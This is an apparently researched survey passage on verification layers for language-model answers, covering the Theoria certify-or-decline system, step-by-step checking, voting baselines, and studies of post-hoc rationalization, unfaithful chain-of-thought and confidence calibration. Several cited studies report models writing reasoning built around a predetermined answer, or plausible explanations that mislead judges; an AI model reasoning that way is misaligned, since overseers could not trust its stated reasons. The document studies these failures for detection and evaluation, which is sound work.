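The system can try to resolve a serious objection with a convention lift, which adds a standard convention to the proof as an explicit premise. The convention must be one that practitioners assume by default, have a published source, and fully resolve the objection. If the equation above had described a square whose area is three times its side length, a convention lift might have added the premise that a side has positive length, and the answer 3 would have stood.

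Ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated, so a checker that never added any would decline almost all of it. When Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT without its search for missing premises, the share of reasoning chains that passed fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on logic puzzles and from 15.2% to 0.6% on tax law.

If an objection survives both the filter and the convention lift, the formalizer gets the verdict and can correct the proof or send the problem back to the solver for a new answer. Theoria limits the number of corrections and new answers, and declines when the attempts run out. The formalizer writes the proof after the solver has answered, so a certified proof is an argument for the answer and doesn't show how the solver found it.

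### Checking steps in 2023

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) presented an earlier version of this idea in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had GPT-3.5 number the facts in a problem and mark each reasoning step with the numbers of the statements it used. The same model then checked each step, given only those statements.

They tested this on 100 reasoning chains from each of six datasets. Human annotators judged half of the chains sound and half flawed, so guessing would get 50% right. When GPT-3.5 checked whole chains written in the usual way, it approved 97% of the sound ones but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, for an average of 52%. Checking step by step raised the average to 69%, with 85% of sound chains approved and 54% of flawed ones caught. When the model saw all the earlier statements at each step, the average was only 57%, so most of the improvement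 came from leaving out irrelevant material. Theoria's judges receive the whole proof as context, but they are also much stronger models.

Ling and colleagues also used the checks to filter answers before a vote. GPT-3.5 wrote ten chains per problem and judged each step three times, or 150 checks if every chain has five steps. If no chain passed, the system could answer "unknown". The filter slightly lowered accuracy compared with a plain vote, partly because it discarded correct answers that had flawed reasoning. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly subtracted two rainfall figures but cited only one of the two facts it needed.

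Checking whether each step follows from the last doesn't catch a misread question. One problem asks how many pennies Melanie has, but GPT-3.5 converted her quarters into cents and added them. Every later step followed from that, so the checks found nothing wrong. Theoria has the same weakness. If the initial state has "at least" where the question has "at most", and the judge for that state misses the error, the rest of the proof can be flawless even though it answers the wrong question.

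### Expert questions

Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria with frontier models on a random sample of 200 questions from HLE-Verified Gold, a subset of Humanity's Last Exam whose answers other researchers had rechecked. Runs on 185 questions finished, and the other 15 crashed or triggered content filters. For comparison, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 judged each of the solver's answers as a whole and gave it a confidence score, and the researchers kept the 105 highest-scoring answers to match Theoria's coverage.

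| Method | Answers returned | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, with web search | 185 | 155 | 83.8% |
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus, top 105 scores | 105 | 97 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5, top 105 scores | 105 | 98 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus, free to abstain | 148 | 134 | 90.5% |
| Majority of Theoria and the two judges | 109 | 102 | 93.6% |

Theoria's answers were more reliable than the solver's, but no more reliable than those a single judge selected. The differences among the three methods that returned 105 answers could easily be due to chance, and Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that precision alone doesn't justify Theoria. They point out that Claude Opus, when free to abstain, returned 14 wrong answers, compared with Theoria's 9. It also returned 38 more correct answers, and many users would therefore prefer it.

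The improvement over the solver came from selecting which questions to certify. On the 105 questions that Theoria certified, the solver's own answers were right 97 times and Theoria's final answers were right 96 times, so repair produced no net gain on these questions.

A better argument for Theoria is that it makes different mistakes from the other two methods. It shared only two of its nine errors with Claude Opus and four with GPT-5.5. Of the 67 answers that all three methods accepted, 65 were right. However, the majority vote got only four more answers right than GPT-5.5 alone, and both made seven errors.

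Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" precision of 100%, which counts a certified answer as right if model graders find its disagreement with the answer key defensible. Their follow-up doesn't fully support this, so the 91.4% is the safer figure. A panel of four models reviewed the nine disputed answers twice, once with the sources hidden and once with them labeled. It consistently favored Theoria's answer on two and the key's on one, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six.

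Theoria certified 34 of 65 answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and 33 of those 34 were right. But 26 of the 31 answers it declined were also right. In organic chemistry, it certified only 7 of 22 answers, because multi-step syntheses are hard to rewrite in the required form.

### Proofs with planted errors

The format's advantage is clearer when the type of error is known. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs, each with one planted error, in 15 fields from algebra to economics. GPT-5.5 with web search judged them either step by step in Theoria's format or as a whole in a single call.

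| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) |
| Made-up citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90.0%) |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 19 (95.0%) | 19 (95.0%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Of the 11 additional errors caught, 9 were hidden premises and 2 were made-up citations. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted an advantage on these two types and none on arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. A wrong number is just as visible in prose, and deciding whether a theorem's conditions hold takes the same judgment in either format.

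The experiment doesn't show which part of the design helped. The whole-proof judge lacked the before-and-after states, the specialized prompts and the separate check of each step, and it had only one call. Several whole-proof checks using as many tokens in total as the step-by-step checks might have narrowed the gap.

A judge that rejects more readily will catch more planted errors, so its false alarms have to be counted too. In a smaller test with 24 handmade flawed proofs and 6 sound ones, neither method ended up rejecting a sound proof. Six sound proofs are too few to rule out a problem with false alarms, especially since Theoria declined so many right answers on GPQA Diamond.

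### The same system on open-weight models

In November 2026, Gupta and colleagues, including both of Theoria's creators, tested it with much smaller models. In their "strong" configuration, Qwen3-14B solved the problems and judged the steps, and gpt-oss-20b was the formalizer. They ran it three times on each set of questions: 100 from GPQA, all 30 from AIME 2025 and the first 100 from MATH-500. The last column below is coverage multiplied by precision.

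| Benchmark | Solver's first answer right | Coverage | Precision | Right answers returned, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% | 30.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% | 20.0% |
| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 85.3% |

On GPQA, the solver alone got 56.3% of all questions right. Theoria's 87.6% accuracy covers only the 35% of questions it answered. Out of 100 questions, Theoria returned about 31 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and left 65 unanswered. Compared with the solver alone, it gives the user about 25 fewer right answers and about 39 fewer wrong ones.

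The tradeoff is poor on MATH-500, where Theoria withheld about 11 right answers per hundred problems to avoid 2 wrong ones. The AIME precision is calculated from only 19 certified answers in 90 attempts.

The convention lift may be a weak point. Of the 105 certified GPQA answers, 54 needed no added convention, and 52 of those were right (96.3%). The other 51 needed at least one, and 40 of those were right (78.4%). Some conventions were harmless, such as setting the speed of light to 1, but others narrowed the question. Questions that need a convention may simply be harder, so the lower precision doesn't prove that the lifts caused the errors.

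### Voting with the same number of tokens

Theoria outputs about as many tokens for one GPQA problem as the solver does for eight answers (44,761 against 5,284 per answer, from the first section). Gupta and colleagues therefore compared Theoria with a vote that returns an answer only if all the samples agree.

About an eighth of the samples contained no readable answer, mostly because they were empty. The result depends on whether one counts these samples as disagreement or leaves them out of the vote.

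| Method | Tokens, relative to Theoria | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria | – | 35% | 87.6% |
| 8 answers, unreadable ones count as disagreement | Same output | 35% | 82.9% |
| 8 answers, unreadable ones ignored | Same output | 57% | 82.5% |
| 19 answers, unreadable ones ignored | Same total | 47% | 85.1% |
| 30 answers, unreadable ones ignored | 1.57 times the total | 41% | 92.7% |

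At the same coverage, Theoria's precision was 4.8 points higher than the eight-answer vote's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the data don't establish that either method is better or that the two are equally good. Ignoring unreadable samples made the eight-answer vote far more useful, with 47 right answers and 10 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with Theoria's 31 and 4. With 30 samples, voting had higher precision and coverage than Theoria but used about 50% more tokens.

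Voting has also been hard to beat in other comparisons of this kind. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had Llama-3.1-8B solve competition problems and trained a copy of it to write out checks of each solution. They measured computation as

cost = number of solutions × (1 + 2 × checks per solution),

because a check could be twice as long as a solution. One solution with 32 checks costs as much as 65 solutions without any. With an equal number of solutions, checking beat voting. Once they counted the checks, it took 8 times as much computation to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The hardest problems gained the most from checking.

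Certify-or-decline systems can need far fewer model calls when they use frontier models. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended an answer through three to five claims while Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the weakest one. The system returned the answer only if Haiku accepted it and Sonnet had never changed it. On GPQA Diamond, this took about three calls per question and gave 84.2% precision at 77% coverage. Forcing Haiku to make at least one challenge doubled the calls and gave 89.9% precision at 65% coverage. Returning an answer only when eight Sonnet samples agreed took eight calls but beat this stricter version on both measures, with 91.5% precision at 72% coverage.

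The methods made different errors, as Theoria and the whole-answer judges did. The stricter version and the vote both accepted the answers to 107 of the 198 questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

The checker also has to know enough about the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were right 15.2% of the time, about 7 points less often than the rest. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, the accepted answers were right 59.0% of the time and the rest 31.0%. Finding out whether accepted answers are right less often than the rest requires an answer key, although Sedoc and colleagues describe such a reversal as a warning sign that doesn't need one.

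### Declines without a verdict

A decline should mean that a judge found a fault in the argument, but in the open-weight tests it often meant that the formalizer had failed to produce a usable proof. Gupta and colleagues traced this in a separate run on 100 problems with Qwen3-14B in every role. Twelve problems ended in technical errors. Of the other 88, 52 ended with an invalid proof that never reached a judge. The formalizer rejected the solver's reasoning in another 15, so no judge saw anything in 67 of the 88.

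Many of these failures were clerical. In 117 of 277 responses, the formalizer put the label of a fact in the slot meant for the answer. Replacing only the formalizer with gpt-oss-20b raised coverage from 14.5% to 30.0%. Gupta and colleagues did not trace the failures in that comparison, but the result suggests a builder should improve the formalizer before the judges.

Technical errors were also common in the main tests. On GPQA, 112 of the 300 attempts ended in errors, nearly all because a model got stuck in its loop of calls. On AIME, 69 of 90 attempts failed this way and only 2 ended in a recorded decline. A system that sends every unanswered question to a human expert would therefore send many whose answers it had never examined. It could retry the technical failures instead, but only if it recorded why each question went unanswered.

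### Right answers with rejected proofs

To test whether the certified proofs were valid, Gupta and colleagues had outside models review the 105 GPQA chains without the answer key. GPT-5.6-terra reviewed all of them. It accepted 71, found an unsupported step in 20, and found an incorrect step in 14. Claude Opus reviewed only 57 because of an interruption. Depending on how one combines their verdicts, the models accepted 61.0% to 67.6% of the chains, although 87.6% of the answers were right.

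As the first section mentioned, the auditor rejected 25 chains with right answers. The totals imply that it also accepted 4 chains with wrong answers, since 67 of the 71 accepted chains had right ones. It therefore accepted about 73% of the chains with right answers and 31% of those with wrong ones.

Human graders have found a similar gap in mathematics. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 former olympiad contestants and finalists graded over 5,000 proofs written by language models. On competition problems with a final answer, OpenAI's o3 scored almost 30% lower when a correct proof was also required, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 8% lower. The two models had given about the same number of correct answers, so answer accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of their proofs.

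The same study gives some reason to take model auditors seriously. GPT-5 agreed with the human grade on 89.3% of proofs, close to the 90.4% agreement between two humans. However, of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested on proofs the models had written themselves, three were less accurate on those than on other models' proofs.

Small models could not replace large ones as auditors in the Theoria audit. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b accepted about 89% to 94% of the certified chains, but their verdicts agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. The two commercial auditors agreed on 46 of the 57 chains they both reviewed.

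No human expert or formal proof checker has settled which chains are valid. The auditors also saw a shortened version of each proof, without the complete list of statements at every step, so some of the gaps they reported may not exist in the full version. Benchmarks with human labels for each step, such as *Hard2Verify* (2025), could measure how often the judges are wrong. For some chains, a program such as Lean could check a formal translation of the proof, but someone would still have to confirm that the translation matches the original question.

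## Whether reasoning written after an answer explains that answer

Theoria's formalizer writes a proof after the solver has answered, and any layer that has a model justify a finished answer does much the same. Such reasoning can't have caused the answer, and it may be rationalization, meaning that the model produced the steps because they lead to that answer.

### Measuring rationalization

Some developers use reverse chain-of-thought generation, in which a model gets a question and its answer and writes the reasoning that connects them. They do this to make training data when good answers are plentiful but worked solutions are scarce. This is risky because a model trained on such reasoning later has to work without seeing the answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reasoning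 depends on the visible answer.

Their simplest measure, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question. A model can avoid those words and still steer toward the answer, so the other two measures use probabilities. Trajectory anchoring is the average, over points in the reasoning, of

entropy of the next token without the answer in the prompt − entropy with it.

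Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. If seeing the answer shifts the probabilities of two tokens from 50/50 to 90/10, entropy falls by 0.53 bits, to 0.47.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how far the reasoning gives the answer away:

1 − (surprisal of the answer given question and reasoning / surprisal given the question alone).

Surprisal is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens. If it falls from 2 bits to 1.5, the score is 25%. A sound derivation also makes its conclusion easier to predict, so a high score doesn't prove that the reasoning is a rationalization. The score is useful when compared with the score for reasoning that the same model writes without seeing the answer.

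Peng and colleagues used questions people had asked chatbots on the site LMArena, with polished answers from Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the reasoning under several instructions. The table gives the average entropy difference multiplied by 100, and probabilistic anchoring as a percentage. The percentages are small because the answers are long and their exact wording is hard to predict.

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring |
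|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 2.3 | 0.3% |
| Seeing the answer, plain request | 31.5 | 5.8% |
| Told not to reveal the answer until the end | 34.7 | 5.6% |
| Told the same more forcefully | 34.7 | 5.5% |
| Writing an abstract plan first | 22.8 | 4.6% |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of answer words in the reasoning but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, and compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear. They haven't tested that mechanism, and the effect may be small. On their normalized scale, the increase was about 11% for this model and about 2% for Qwen3-8B.

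### Planning without the answer's content

In their own remedy, the model writes a skeleton before the reasoning. Each line has a tag, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short note on what to do. The note may be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from this skeleton.

The model still sees the answer at both stages, and most of the dependence on it remains. The skeleton removed 30% of the trajectory anchoring and 22% of the probabilistic anchoring above the levels found in reasoning written without the answer. Peng and colleagues write that the method doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning.

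They also trained models on the different kinds of reasoning, which Qwen3-235B wrote for 100,000 questions. ArenaHard tests models on open-ended requests like those in the training data. In the last row, the model that wrote the reasoning had first been trained in the skeleton format.

| Reasoning used to train Qwen3-8B | ArenaHard | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
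| Plain request | 50.8 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told forcefully to hide the answer | 52.8 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, trained writer | 59.5 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeleton versions did best among the trained models, but every version made Qwen3-8B much worse at competition mathematics. Peng and colleagues blame a confident, linear style that models pick up from rationalized reasoning, and the lack of comparable mathematics in the training questions. They give no AIME score for a model trained on ordinary forward reasoning about the same questions, so the two causes are hard to separate. In a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, a model trained on forward reasoning scored 45.2 and one trained on plain reverse reasoning scored 44.0, so seeing the answer lowered the score only slightly there.

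The study provides less evidence about checking wrong answers because its answers were good by design. A layer also has to prompt for reasons when the answer is false.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

Putting the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it produces the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a linear probe to try to predict a model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from its activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning begins. They tested Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion on four kinds of yes-or-no question.

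The researchers also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
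| Judging social behavior | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The answer was least readable in advance on logical deduction, where reasoning also improved accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% of those questions right without reasoning and 89.6% with it. The answer was almost perfectly readable in advance on anachronisms, and removing the reasoning rarely changed it. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers, so an answer that is readable early can still change.

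To test whether the early signal influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model wrote. They pushed toward "no" when the model had correctly answered "yes", and toward "yes" when it had correctly answered "no". In every combination of model and task, this changed more answers than random pushes of the same size. Random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as would be expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, where random pushes changed fewer answers than in the smaller models.

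The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. On one sports question, the pushed model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In another case, a model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. A layer that tests only whether conclusions follow from the reasoning would catch the second error but not the first, where the conclusion follows from a false claim.

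GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning given for a random sample of 200 changed answers. In 47 cases, a false premise supported the conclusion, as in the Messi example. In 40, the premises were true but didn't support the conclusion, as in the limes example. Another 108 had both faults, and it classified the other 5 as sound. Reasoning with both faults became more common as the push got stronger, so part of the effect is probably general damage to the model.

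The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than through an early decision. On gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length, the push had a negligible effect, and the answer was harder to read in advance on every task except anachronisms. So the best evidence for early answers comes from small models without that training, on questions they can mostly answer at once.

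### How a prior belief slants the reasoning

A model's initial leaning toward an answer can also affect which reasons it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure a model's prior belief by the probabilities it gives to the answer options before reasoning. The belief is strong if one option gets nearly all the probability.

On CommonsenseQA, when Mistral-7B had a strong initial belief, its reasoning was shorter, focused more on the chosen option and included fewer reasons against the others. The model also tended to end with its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra word problems, where initial beliefs matter less.

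Short reasoning about a confident answer may just mean that the question was easy, but another experiment is harder to explain that way. Wan and colleagues had Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B each read reasoning by the other model that supported a different answer from its own. They kept only reasoning that contained enough information to settle the question. A model adopted the other answer 57% to 83% of the time when its belief was weak, and 38% to 51% of the time when its belief was strong. Resisting isn't always a mistake, since the model's own answer may be right. But an argument is less likely to correct an error that the model holds confidently, and a belief score also tends to miss those errors.

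### Finding unfaithful reasoning

A layer could filter out rationalized reasoning if it looked different from other reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had two experts label 1,183 reasoning chains from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts judged 23% of the chains with right answers and 52% of those with wrong answers to be unfaithful. They judged that about 42% of the unfaithful chains were built around a predetermined answer, and that most of the rest were unfaithful because of gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps.

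Shen and colleagues then compared eleven detectors. The best was a language model that read the whole chain and judged its faithfulness. Its F1 score averaged 62 out of 100 across the models and datasets, compared with 32 for random guessing. It averaged 72 on chains from Llama and Qwen but only 52 on those from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Another detector inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. It averaged 45 and worked best on mathematics, where later steps usually depend on earlier ones.

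Even 62 may be too high. The experts couldn't see inside the models, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. They would have labeled a smooth rationalization without those signs as faithful. A judge that reads the same text has an advantage on such labels over a test that changes the reasoning, even if the test comes closer to measuring faithfulness.

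Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the concepts active inside a model when it answered immediately with those active when it answered after reasoning. They tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. To identify the concepts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, each roughly matching a concept. They then removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

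Removing shared concepts lowered that probability much more than removing other concepts at random, but the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop. When overlap was above the median, the drop was also above the median 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some influential concepts also never appeared in the written reasoning. These results concern concepts inside the model, not how convincing the text is to a reader, but they suggest that relevant-sounding content is unlikely to identify what drove the answer.

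The test includes only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. A rationalization could activate the same concepts as the direct answer it justifies, so a large drop doesn't prove that the written steps helped produce the answer.

### When the origin of an argument matters

Reasoning written after an answer can still be useful, because for some purposes its origin doesn't matter. Suppose a model says that 8,051 is not a prime number because 83 × 97 = 8,051. It may have remembered the factors, guessed them, or produced them only because a layer prompted it for a reason, but anyone can check them by multiplying. To accept a proof, a reader needs true premises and steps that follow from them, so Theoria's design can work without any claim about the solver's thinking.

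Diagnosing an error does require a faithful explanation. Suppose a shop's support model writes that customers have 30 days to return a product, when the limit is 14. Asked why, it writes that it relied on an old policy page. If it did, deleting the page will fix the error. If it instead learned "30 days" from other shops' policies during training, the error will continue after the page is deleted. The explanation is reasonable in both cases, so the shop can find out which is true only by removing the page and asking about the return limit again.

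In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify the author of a text by age, then learned the correct answer and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used words such as "stereotype" about its own reasoning in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. In separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. Its self-diagnosis may well be right, but confirming it would require changing the stereotyped details and checking whether the guess changed too.

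Arguments written after the answer are easiest to defend when they are deductive. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, no omitted fact can overturn it. Most practical arguments weigh evidence instead, so an omitted fact can change the conclusion. "The patient has a fever and a cough, so this is probably flu" sounds reasonable until one learns that the patient recently visited a malaria region. Reasoning written to support "flu" is more likely to leave out the trip, just as Mistral-7B gave fewer reasons against the other options when it had a strong belief. For arguments like this, even a reader who only wants to know whether to accept the conclusion has reason to care how the argument was produced. A verification layer can reduce the problem by also asking the model for the best case against the answer.

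### When a model's own argument raises its score

A layer that asks for reasons and then scores the answer may be measuring how persuasive the model is. Suppose a model gives "Upton Sinclair" a score of 0.3, which is odds of 0.43. The layer has it write an argument for that answer, then asks again with the argument in the prompt. The amount by which the score should rise depends on the likelihood ratio from the section on Explicit Strategy Verification:

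share of right answers the model can argue for convincingly / share of wrong answers it can argue for convincingly.

If those shares are 95% and 90% (invented numbers), the ratio is about 1.06, and the score should rise only to 0.31. If the model treats the argument as though the ratio were 5, the score rises to 0.68. The answer then passes a threshold of 0.5, although the argument provides almost no evidence that the answer is true.

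The most direct evidence for this effect comes from models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but it made the probability of the answer's tokens worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The reasoning settles on an answer before the model writes its final one, so the final answer is easy to predict whether or not it is true. In one example, a model measured an object as 3 inches instead of 2, and the probability of the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain this, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average.

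Agreement among ten samples stayed reliable and often improved with reasoning. Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave mixed results.

Results for confidence ratings also conflict. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence stated after answering is usually slightly better calibrated and more predictive than confidence stated before, especially in mathematics. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found the reverse for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems, where the calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. In *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), reasoning before answering raised confidence most when the answer was wrong. The effect also varies by model. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), going from low to high reasoning effort raised the calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

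The conflict may come partly from what the reasoning is for. Solving a problem can reveal that it is hard, which is useful for scoring, but defending an answer already given may not reveal anything. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studies explanations written to defend a given answer. A model received an image, a question and a candidate answer, and was told to explain the answer as if it had reached it itself. These explanations misled the models that judged the answers.

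A model's stated confidence may not track truth well even when the model hasn't written an argument for its answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers with right ones before asking for its confidence, and the confidence dropped. It dropped by a comparable amount when the replacement was another plausible wrong answer. The rating seemed to depend on whether the model had chosen the answer, and hardly at all on whether the answer was correct.

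None of these experiments compares a model's true/false scores for a fixed answer with and without the model's own defense of that answer in the prompt. A builder with labeled questions can run that comparison by generating one defense and making two scoring calls per answer. If adding the defense lowers AUROC, the layer should score the answer before requesting reasons.

Training may also help. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to output a confidence score before and after reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, one such model's average confidence rose from 0.785 before reasoning to 0.835 after it when the answer was right, and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 when the answer was wrong.
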